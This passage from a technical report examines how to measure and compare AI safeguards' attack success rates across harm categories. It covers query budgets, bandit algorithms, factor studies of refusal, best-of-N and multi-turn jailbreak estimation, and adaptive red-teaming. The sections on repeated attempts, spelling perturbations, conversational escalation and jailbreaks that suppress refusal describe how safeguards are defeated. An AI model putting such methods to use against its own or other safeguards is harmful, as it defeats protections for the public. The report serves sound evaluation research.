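But the simulated problem was very easy. Each category had five options, one with a mean reward of 1 and four with a mean reward of 0. The best option was the first in half of the categories and the second in the other half. The gap between the best option and the rest was as large as the standard deviation of the noise. For a developer looking for a gap of 5 percentage points between rates near 20%, the standard deviation of the noise is about eight times the gap. Du and colleagues also have no proof that the first term is necessary, only a conjecture.

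The published settings require too many queries for a small table. The first design uses batches of 18,000d queries in every category. With ten safeguards and 20 categories, the first batches alone would take 3.6 million queries, two and a half times as many as equal allocation. The batches are this large because of a rounding step for general features. If each safeguard has its own feature, one query per safeguard makes a perfectly balanced batch. A developer would need to adapt the algorithm to her case and recalculate its guarantee.

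### Pairs of safeguards

Many systems combine an input classifier with an output classifier, and an attack has to get past both. If the two miss attacks independently, the rate at which both miss is the product of their separate miss rates. For example, classifiers that miss 10% and 20% of attacks would together miss 2%. The developer could then test far fewer pairs and predict the performance of the rest.

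*Multi-task Representation Learning for Pure Exploration in Bilinear Bandits* (Mukherjee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory for such products. Each option is a pair with features x and z, and its expected reward in category m is xᵀΘ_m z. The matrix Θ_m has a low rank r, which is 1 in the example of independent classifiers. As in Du and colleagues' model, all categories share the matrices that turn features into hidden scores. Here the first member of the pair has k₁ scores and the second has k₂.

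Their algorithm, GOBLIN, first learns the shared matrices, then estimates the low-rank matrix for each category, and then eliminates inferior pairs. The main term of its bound is M(k₁ + k₂)r/Δ². DouExpDes, treating each pair as one option with k₁k₂ hidden scores, would give Mk₁k₂/Δ². With four scores on each side and a rank of 1, GOBLIN reduces the factor multiplying M/Δ² from 16 to 8. With two on each side, the factor is 4 for both algorithms, so GOBLIN has no advantage. In small proof-of-concept experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, GOBLIN needed fewer samples than DouExpDes.

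Real classifiers may tend to miss the same attacks. If every attack that gets past the first classifier in the example also gets past the second, the pair misses 10%, five times the predicted rate. This dependence raises the rank, and a tester who assumes a rank of 1 could choose the wrong pair.

### Many safeguards from one set of judged results

A linear assumption can also help within a single category. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) estimates the performance of K fixed policies (rules for choosing an action) from one set of results. Here, each safeguard would be a policy, and its action would be the response the user receives. The paper assumes that seeing what each policy chooses takes little effort, but finding out how good the choice was takes a lot. This fits a developer who can generate responses automatically but needs experts to judge them.

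In PRISMA, the tester first runs every safeguard on the same requests and records the average features of each safeguard's responses, without judging them. She uses these averages to divide the queries to be judged among the safeguards so that the least certain estimate is as precise as possible. She then has the responses to those queries judged and fits one linear formula that predicts harmfulness from the features. Finally, she applies the formula to each safeguard's average features to estimate its attack success rate.

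The number of judged results grows in proportion to

ρ* · ln(K) / ε²,

where ρ* measures how hard it is for one sample to cover all the safeguards, and is never more than d. (If ρ* is below 1, the bound uses 1 instead.) Separate tests would require a number that grows as K ln(K)/ε². So a developer with hundreds of candidates and a short list of features could save a great deal.

The constants are again large. For ten safeguards, five features, a 5-point margin and a δ of 5%, the settings in the paper require at least 134 million judged results if rates can be anywhere up to 100%, compared with 11,990 for testing each safeguard separately. The paper also has a simpler bound for a tester who already knows the average features exactly. Its main term implies that, with results scored 0 or 1, sharing needs fewer results than separate testing once there are more than about 16ρ* safeguards.

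Dragazis and colleagues prove only an upper bound and report no experiments. Their theorem covers only one population of requests, so the tester would have to repeat the procedure 20 times for 20 categories, unless she could assume the same linear formula holds in all of them.

None of these four papers tests its method on a language model or a safeguard, and no other published work appears to do so.

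### If the pattern is only approximate

No real table of rates will have rank exactly two. Suppose every true rate lies within η of the linear pattern and the tester has learned B correctly. How far off could her choice be, even with unlimited queries?

The answer depends on how much her estimates can magnify the misfit. She predicts each rate from a weighted combination of the results for the safeguards she queried, so their departures from the pattern enter the prediction with the same weights. Let λ_i be the share of queries that go to safeguard i, let x_i now stand for its k hidden scores, and let V = Σ λ_i x_i x_iᵀ. The error in the predicted rate of a safeguard with scores x is then at most

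η + η · Σ λ_i |xᵀV⁻¹x_i| ≤ η(1 + √k).

The first η is the safeguard's own departure from the pattern. The rest follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that a G-optimal design keeps xᵀV⁻¹x at or below k for every safeguard.

Choosing between two safeguards involves two such errors, so the chosen one can be worse than the best by as much as 2η(1 + √k). With two hidden qualities (k = 2) and every rate within 1 point of the pattern (η = 1), this is 4.8 points, which leaves almost none of a 5-point tolerance for chance. To keep half of the tolerance for chance, every rate would have to be within about half a point of the pattern.

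More queries don't reduce this error. They narrow the confidence interval around the linear model's prediction, but the interval doesn't account for the model's misfit, so with enough queries it will exclude the true rate.

### One category that breaks the pattern

The damage is worse if most categories follow the pattern closely and one doesn't follow it at all. In the invented table below, classifier A is the best in 19 categories but does badly on weapons. For simplicity, the two settings of each classifier have the same rate.

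| Classifier | Each of 19 categories | Weapons | Average of all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 45% | 11.75% |
| B | 20% | 15% | 19.75% |
| C, D and E | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A developer who follows the pilot plan picks her pilot category at random, so she has a 19 in 20 chance of picking one other than weapons. If she does, she will almost certainly select A. When she reaches weapons, she tests only the two settings of A, finds that both fail about 45% of the time, and certifies one of them as the best safeguard for weapons to within 5 points. B is 30 points better, but she never tested it on weapons. Her actual chance of error is close to 100%, not the 5% she states. If she picks weapons as the pilot, she will select B and be wrong in the other 19 categories.

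Pooling the results doesn't help. A's average is 8 points better than B's, so more queries in all the categories would only make her more confident that A is the common best classifier.

OSRL-SC has some protection against this. It reserves some queries for cells it has rarely sampled, and if its estimates contradict the assumption of a common best classifier, it samples the least-tested cell next. With 200 cells, though, the reserved queries begin only after 10,000 total queries and reach 100 per cell after 40,000. The guarantee doesn't cover tables that break the assumption, even if the algorithm detects the contradiction.

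With the linear model, the developer might not notice that A does badly on weapons. In the 19 regular categories, one hidden quality explains all the failure rates, so A always fails half as often as B and a third as often as C. If she assumes that k is 1, she estimates this pattern from an average in which weapons counts for only one twentieth. She then needs to estimate only one number for each category, its difficulty. The second design sends all the queries to C, D and E, because their high failure rates let her estimate difficulty most precisely. They fail 30% of the time on weapons, as they do everywhere else. The model therefore predicts a failure rate of about 12% for A on weapons, where she has not tested it at this stage.

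Du and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the categories' weights are spread over all k hidden dimensions. Setting k to 2 would violate this assumption, because only one category would provide evidence about the second dimension.

A validation sample of the kind described earlier, with 26,740 fresh queries to the 20 winners, would show that A fails 45% of the time on weapons. The linear model predicted 12%, so the developer would know that the model was wrong. With the pilot plan, she has already seen the 45% but has no prediction to compare it with, and the rate might be high only because weapons is a hard category. She has to test B on weapons to find out that B is better.

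### What a check of every category costs

A developer who doubts the pattern can estimate all 200 cells roughly and look for any category in which a safeguard with a different classifier seems better than the one she chose. If every observed rate is within t of the true one, this check will find any gap larger than 2t. The table shows how many queries it takes with a δ of 5%.

| Largest gap the check could miss | Queries per cell | Queries in all |
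| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points | 200 | 40,000 |
| 20 points | 450 | 90,000 |
| 10 points | 1,798 | 359,600 |
| 5 points | 7,190 | 1,438,000 |

A check as strict as the original tolerance takes as many queries as testing without any assumption, and no cleverer check can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose the developer assumes that at least 19 categories share the same best classifier, but doesn't know which one might be the exception. Any rival could then be the best in any one category. By the earlier argument about two worlds, she has to query every rival in every category to rule this out, so the total grows as KM/ε², just as it does without the assumption.

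Rough checks are affordable, however, and they catch the worst mistakes. The developer could follow the pilot plan, add the 30-point check, and fully retest all ten safeguards in any category that looks suspicious. If she divides her 5% error allowance equally among the three parts and has to retest only weapons, this takes

355,710 + 45,000 + 80,690 = 481,400 queries,

a third of the cost without any assumption. She can then claim that her choice for weapons is within 5 points of the best. For the other 19 categories, she can claim 5 points if the assumption holds there, and 30 points if it doesn't.

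## Measurements: how far harm categories behave alike

Shared structure saves queries only if real safeguards have it. To look for it, we can split every attack success rate in the table of safeguards and categories into four parts:

p(k, m) = overall average + safeguard effect + category effect + remainder.

The safeguard effect is the difference between safeguard k's average and the overall average, and the category effect is the difference between category m's average and the overall average. The remainder, which statisticians call the interaction, is what those two effects don't explain. If it were zero in every cell, the same safeguard would be best in every category, and a developer could pick it from one pilot category. This would work even if categories differed greatly, as long as the differences were the same for all safeguards.

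### Scores by category

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. The prompts fall into ten subcategories, which range in size from terrorism, with 87 prompts, to illegal weapons, with nine. A panel of three language models answered four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmfulness of each response. A model's score is the average percentage of questions that a majority of the panel answered yes, so lower is safer. The score isn't quite an attack success rate, because a response can get partial credit. Overall scores ran from 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 for DeepSeek R1. The paper also gives exact scores in three broad domains for five open-weight models.

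| Model | Political violence and terrorism (132 prompts) | Crime and fraud (188) | Chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons (180) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

The model and domain effects alone reproduce all 15 scores to within 2 points, and chance could explain the remaining differences. Only Qwen and Mixtral swap ranks, by less than 3 points each time, and a tester with a 5-point tolerance would accept either. A developer would hope for this result, but the test is easy because the five models are mostly far apart, whereas a developer's candidates may be close together, and because each domain averages over several subcategories that might differ.

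The subcategory scores are too noisy to settle that. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.6 on illegal weapons against 17.2 overall (lower is safer), but the illegal weapons subcategory has only nine prompts. Even nine harmless responses in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 28%.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports F1 scores for separate guard classifiers. F1 combines the share of harmful content a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prompts based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 over all the classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The category had a large effect on scores, but these averages don't show whether the classifiers' ranking differed between the two categories.

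*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safeguards, including specialized classifiers and general-purpose models instructed to act as classifiers. Its main test has 11 harm categories with 100 prompts each. The best safeguards of both types caught 93% to 96% of harmful content.

Those are overall figures, and the test is too small to show which safeguard is best in each category. With 100 prompts, a detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Under the equal-allocation formula, 100 queries in each of 363 cells would certify a winner in every category only to within 44 points.

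Some of the apparent differences between categories also come from the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings of the judge's instructions on the same responses from six models. Changing the wording shifted the measured rate of harmful responses far more in some categories than in others. The ranking of the models was steadier. On average, switching from one wording to another changed the order of 5% or 6% of model pairs, mostly pairs in the middle of the ranking.

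### How many dimensions explain the scores

Researchers with results from many models on many prompts can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden scores that would explain why the results rise and fall together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes it as a way to separate the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 315 harmful requests in ten languages from 61 configurations of 16 models. The requests cover 18 harm categories, with about 20 requests in a typical category. The first factor explained 7.4 times as much variation as the second, and they conclude that safety is primarily one-dimensional. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline, against a cutoff of 3.

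They also found that, after accounting for the common factor, results on two prompts in the same category have an average correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.004 for prompts in different categories. So knowing that a model did unexpectedly badly on one fraud prompt barely helps predict how it will do on another.

In the same study, however, the 61 configurations' rankings of the categories by difficulty agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations. If the remainder were zero, the same categories would be hardest for all of them. A generally safe model can therefore still have its own weak categories. Nearly all the configurations were safest on requests for personal information, which got a safe response 97.8% of the time overall. Fraud's rank varied widely, with the middle half of the configurations spread over ten of the 18 ranks.

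The choice of models probably strengthens the first factor too. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, with failure rates from 5% to 28%, while every other family stayed below 12%. When a panel mixes weak models with strong ones, failure rates will rise and fall together across categories. That correlation doesn't help a developer who has already discarded the weak models.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked at whole benchmarks instead of harm categories. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used item response theory, which exam designers use to put test-takers and questions on one scale. Each model has an ability S, and each prompt has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. The probability of a safe response is

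1 / (1 + exp(−a(S − b))).

They fitted this model to each benchmark separately and then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. By comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. Safety scores therefore correlate less strongly with one another than capability scores do.

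Truthfulness isn't a harm category, and some of the eight benchmarks measure quite different things, so 47% understates how alike harm categories are. The third factor may reflect the scoring method rather than harm, because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight scored by string matching. The most relevant figure is the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two broad collections of harmful requests. Even with this high correlation, about 15% of pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks if abilities are normally distributed. These would mostly be pairs with similar abilities, which are the ones a developer needs to tell apart.

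Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this structure to estimate several benchmarks' full scores from about ten well-chosen prompts, cutting the number of prompts by 97% to 99%. However, these estimates are predictions with a typical error and no certificate. Even with 25 fixed prompts, the typical error for refusal strictness was 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random prompts. The method also needs a large set of earlier results from other models on the same prompts, which doesn't exist for a new attack.

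For AI agents, the evidence for a common factor is weaker still. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyzed the scores of 18 models on agent-safety and capability tests. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, about as much as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. But when the analysis used ranks instead of raw scores, a standard comparison with random data supported no factor, and the paper does not infer one. A first component explains some variance even in random data, and 18 models are too few to rule out that this one reflects noise.

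Noise can also hide a real factor. When Zhang and colleagues simulated results with a single true factor, the first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. The unexplained variance in any of these studies therefore comes partly from differences between categories and partly from chance, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

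### Evidence from inside models

A single mechanism behind every refusal could explain a common pattern across harm categories. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction governs refusal in the language models they studied. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular way of changing them all together. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding as independent support for their one factor.

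*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. As summarized in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

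*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal directions associated with 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a small core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds.

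A core with a tail would fit the measurements well, because most categories would move together, with some exceptions. But only about half of the 11 kinds concern safety or content policy. The others include refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and these differ from safety refusals more than safety refusals differ from one another. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart for two categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. It recommends reporting robustness for each category, because an attack that defeats one direction may not affect the other.

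All of this evidence comes from small open models and concerns the models' own refusals. Input and output classifiers are separate systems with their own training data, so a developer choosing among classifiers can't rely on this evidence.

### Borrowing strength from other categories

In the factor studies, harm categories behave similarly but not identically. Estimating each category separately makes no use of the similarity, while pooling all the data hides the differences. A developer could instead use a hierarchical model with partial pooling, which pulls each category's estimate toward the common mean, most strongly where there is little data.

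The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) explain how a low score on one reasoning benchmark can inform the estimate for another, and recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks, but notes that evaluators still rarely use them. One exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), whose researchers fitted models with and without pooling across five laboratory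 tasks and chose a pooled one because it predicted left-out results better.

The simplest version of the calculation appears in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024):

estimate = μ + W · (observed rate − μ), with W = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_n²).

Here μ is the mean rate across categories, σ_c is the standard deviation of the true rates, and σ_n is the standard deviation of the chance error in this category's observed rate.

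Suppose a developer has tested one safeguard thoroughly in 19 categories, where the true rates average 20% with a σ_c of 5 points. In the twentieth category, weapons, she can run only 20 queries. At a rate of 20%, the chance error σ_n is 8.9 points, so W = 25 / (25 + 80) = 0.24.

If six of the 20 responses are harmful, the observed rate is 30% and the pooled estimate is 22.4%. The pooled estimate's 95% interval extends 8.6 points either way, compared with 17.5 points without pooling. She would need 84 weapons queries to get the same precision without the other 19 categories, so those categories are worth 64 extra queries. If the categories were more alike, with a σ_c of 2.5 points, the other 19 would be worth 256.

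*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that pulling estimates toward the mean in this way reduces the average squared error over all groups. In the example, the error falls from 80 to 19. But this is an average over categories that follow the assumed bell curve. In the same example, pooling increases the expected squared error for any category whose true rate is more than about 11 points from the mean.

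Now suppose the safeguard's true failure rate on weapons is 50%, so she sees about ten harmful responses in 20. The pooled estimate is 27%, and its interval, from 19% to 36%, excludes the true rate. Without pooling, the interval would run from 27% to 73%. The error can also lead her to choose the worse safeguard for weapons. A rival that fails 30% of the time in every category would get an estimate of about 30% on weapons, so she would prefer the first safeguard even though it fails more often there.

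She could have spotted the problem from the raw count. At a true rate of 20%, ten or more harmful responses in 20 happen only about 0.3% of the time, which is a reason to publish the raw results next to the pooled ones. More queries in the exceptional category also help, because W rises toward 1 as σ_n shrinks. But she would need about 320 queries, 16 times as many as she made, before the pooled estimate for weapons could be expected to come within 5 points of the truth.

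### When the attack changes

Each of these correlations applies to the attacks used to measure it. Knight and colleagues used fixed, single-message prompts. Waibl and colleagues left out prompts optimized against a particular model because their benchmark covers only jailbreaks that don't depend on the target model.

Even switching from one fixed set to another can change how safeguards rank. On plain harmful content, the best specialized classifiers in Waibl and colleagues' test did as well as the best general-purpose models. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Rankings may also change over time. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which reports on the predecessor of the same benchmark,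 found general-purpose models far ahead of specialized ones. Both the safeguards and the prompts had changed by 2026, so it's hard to say which closed the gap.

Translation is a milder change, and Zhang and colleagues found that it affects models differently. Grok failed most often in English (22%) and least often in Bengali (12%), while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Much of the pattern still carried over between languages. The model they fitted ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 94% of the time in ordinary testing, and 87.5% of the time in a language it had not been fitted to.

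A new jailbreak gives no such assurance, because its designer looks for whatever the safeguard handles badly. A jailbreak that defeats the refusal mechanism shared by all categories would raise their failure rates together and leave the correlations intact. One that disguises requests in specialist chemistry vocabulary might raise only the rate for weapons. The developer in the example can't tell from earlier scores which kind she will face. If she keeps her old σ_c of 5 points and the new attack succeeds half the time on weapons, her model will again estimate a failure rate of 27% after ten failures in 20 queries.

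## Experiments and campaigns: what query budgets have bought

The running example's 1.44 million queries would measure how well each safeguard handles single queries. Attackers can repeat a request hundreds of times, and testing every request that often would multiply the number of queries again. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn more from small query budgets, while Anthropic has used large ones for open-ended campaigns.

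### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Two safeguards with the same attack success rate can hold up very differently against repeated attempts. Suppose both fail on 1% of queries. With the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so an attacker who tries each request 1,000 times succeeds on almost all of them. The second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others, so the attacker succeeds on only 1% of requests, however many times they try.

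*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method for predicting from a small test how repeated attempts affect attack success. It assumes that each request has its own success probability and that attempts at the same request are independent. It models the probabilities across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average probability, α/(α + β), is the single-query attack success rate.

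A request with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken:

Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under the approximation, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). If α is 0.37, that factor is 0.43, so the attacker breaks more than half of the remaining requests each time.

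The tester makes n attempts at each request and finds the α and β that make her results most likely. The version that did best in most tests then starts from the share of requests she has already broken and uses only α:

predicted share broken after N = 1 − (1 − share broken after n) · (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and predicted the share of requests that would be broken after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that took each request's observed rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request with no observed successes as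 unbreakable. A request with a 0.5% success probability per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of being broken at least once in 1,000.

Which of two models resists attack better can also depend on the number of attempts. One of the attacks makes small random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization. With HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the attack's fitted single-attempt success rate is 5% against Llama and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, it had broken 98% of the requests on Llama and 93% on GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. (With the other judge, the two models ended up about equal, at 88% and 89%.) The ranking of Llama and Qwen in Angell and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also reversed as attempts increased. A developer who certifies the best safeguard by its single-query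 rate should therefore check how many attempts her attackers can make.

SABER tends to err in the unsafe direction. Its predicted share was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. The largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute some of the misfit to requests that succeed almost always or almost never.

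The method is harder to apply to strong safeguards. If no attempt succeeds, the best-fitting α shrinks toward zero and the method predicts that no attempt ever will, so the tester has to return to the zero-failure formula. If a few requests do succeed, 100 attempts at each of the others can't show whether the safeguard always blocks them or fails once in 10,000 tries, and so can't show whether the share of requests broken eventually levels off. The single-query success rates in the experiment, calculated from the fitted parameters, ranged from 3% to 68%, and Feng and colleagues didn't test the most expensive frontier models.

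Spreading a small budget over many requests helps. With 800 attempts in all, making ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 20 attempts at each of 40. (The results table labels the total as 8,000, but 80 × 10 is 800.) At 800 attempts per cell, a developer could make such predictions for all 200 cells of the running example with 160,000 attempts, a ninth as many as equal allocation needs. However, she would need 80 different requests in every category, and the error in any one cell could be larger than the 3-point average.

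### Intervals for whole conversations

Each SABER attempt is a single message. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead certify the risk from conversations, using a method called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and generated 100 related but milder queries for each goal. A random process then strings five of these queries into a conversation.

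Wang and colleagues used four such processes. One picks queries at random and sometimes adds a standard jailbreak text. Two follow chains of queries with similar meanings, and in one of them the chain has to end close to the harmful goal. The last moves toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. For every combination of goal, process and model, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any response gave away the harmful information. They then calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation would give it away. Across six models, this came to 81,600 conversations, or 408,000 queries.

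The attack is adaptive because it reacts to refusals, but the interval is still valid because each conversation starts afresh and follows the same rule. Each whole conversation counts as one trial, as each whole campaign does in Kaur's analysis.

Fifty trials give wide intervals. If none of the 50 conversations goes wrong, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons, the median interval across the goals was 0.1% to 10.6% with every process, which is the interval for one bad conversation in 50. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median interval was 72% to 94% with the process that adds jailbreak texts.

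Each interval can miss the true rate up to 5% of the time, so about 80 of the 1,632 may be wrong. If all of them had to hold at once, the upper limit after 50 clean conversations would be 20% instead of 7.1%. The medians summarize intervals for individual goals, so they aren't intervals for a category.

The tester can use the same data to draw conclusions about whole categories by pooling the goals in each. The 28 weapons goals provide 1,400 conversations for each model and process. The average rate over these goals is accurate to within 5.2 points, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 48 combinations of model, process and category. The tester could therefore name the best of the six models on weapons, for any one process, with a tolerance of 10.4 points. For cybercrime, with 2,000 conversations, the tolerance would be 8.7 points. With about 400,000 queries, then, the tolerance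 is roughly twice as wide as in the running example, for six models and two categories.

Each certificate holds only for the process that generated the conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge. On cybercrime, the median interval for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 9% to 31% with added jailbreak texts and 32% to 61% with the process that reacts to refusals. On weapons, DeepSeek-R1's was 55% to 82% with the jailbreak texts and 21% to 49% with the process that reacts to refusals. Neither process is the stronger attack on every model, so a ranking based on one may not hold for the other. The intervals don't limit the chance of success for an attacker who writes his own questions, because he isn't sampling from any of the four processes.

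### Finding failures and measuring them

Wang and colleagues gave every goal the same number of conversations. A tester can find serious failures much faster by concentrating on areas where she has already found some. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) measured this gain in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using an airline-booking agent instead of a safeguard.

They had 824 recorded trials of 70 booking scenarios, and replayed them in 30 random orders as if a tester were choosing which scenario to run next. A failure earned points for its consequences: 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and involved a payment or a confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up. They compared six rules for choosing the next scenario:

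- Uniform: take the scenarios in turn.
- Random: pick any scenario with trials left.
- Failure rate: usually pick the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, and pick at random 10% of the time.
- Risk-aware: do the same, but multiply the failure rate by the points.
- Thompson sampling: for each scenario, draw a plausible failure rate given its results so far, multiply it by the points, and pick the highest.
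- Contextual Thompson sampling: also predict each scenario's failure rate from features known in advance, such as whether it involves a payment.

The table shows the points each rule collected, as a share of the most that any choice of trials could have earned.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Failure rate | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
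| Risk-aware | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

Knowing the features in advance helped at 50 and 100 trials. With more trials, each scenario's own results were informative enough that the features made no detectable difference. Thompson sampling, which explores more flexibly, clearly beat the risk-aware rule at 300 and 500 trials, but not between 100 and 200. By 700 trials, few failures were left to find in the recordings, and all four adaptive rules did equally well. Most of the gain at 50 trials therefore came simply from returning to costly scenarios that had already failed.

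For red-teaming, that gain is partly illusory because the scoring counts a repeated failure as much as a new one. With about 12 recorded trials per scenario, five scenarios could use up the whole budget of 50. A red team that breaks a safeguard 12 times with the same request has found only one weakness. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

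They also warn against treating a scenario with few trials as verified safe. Twenty-four of the 70 scenarios never failed in the recordings, but none of those 24 had more than 17 trials. Even 17 trials without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 16%.

The experiment also shows that the raw results of an adaptive search can be misleading. The published failure counts per dollar imply that the same agent failed about 43% of the first 50 trials under the uniform rule and about 87% under contextual Thompson sampling. A developer who reported the second figure as the agent's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about two.

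### Correcting for adaptive choices

Averaging within each scenario first doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose that half of a tester's requests succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, so the true average is 50%. She tries each request once and repeats it once only if it worked. If she divides all her successes by all her attempts, she gets about 61%, because the requests that usually succeed receive more attempts. If she calculates a rate for each request and averages the rates, she gets about 46%, because of the bias described earlier: a request that fails on its first try is scored as 0% and never retried.

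One remedy is the importance weighting described earlier, with weights that change from step to step. Suppose the tester wants the average over 70 scenarios, each with a share of 1/70. If her rule picks a scenario with known probability c at some step, she multiplies that result by (1/70)/c, then averages the weighted results over all steps. The estimate is correct on average, even if the probabilities depend on earlier results.

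Every scenario needs a reasonable chance of selection to keep the weights small. The risk-aware rule picks at random 10% of the time, so no scenario's chance falls below 1/700 while all 70 are available, and no weight exceeds 10. In the worst case, the tester needs about ten times as many trials as with even sampling. If she picks at random half of the time, she needs at most twice as many. She then finds failures more slowly but gets a usable estimate of the failure rate.

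The other remedy is a confidence sequence, an idea that Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a number of queries fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of queries, that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability. It therefore doesn't matter why the tester stopped when she did. The margins in successive elimination already work this way. A simple version gives the interval after n queries an error allowance of δ/(n(n + 1)), which makes its margin

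√( ln(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

With this version, estimating one cell to within 5 points takes about 4,060 queries instead of 738. A tester who plans ten possible stopping points needs only 1,199.

With both remedies, the tester can choose the cell adaptively, but each new query within a cell has to come from the same source as the earlier ones. If a red-teamer rewrites his attack after every refusal, the success rate changes as he goes, and no weighting of single queries can recover a fixed rate from the results. In most large red-teaming campaigns, the red-teamers do revise their attacks this way.

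### Four campaigns against Anthropic's classifiers

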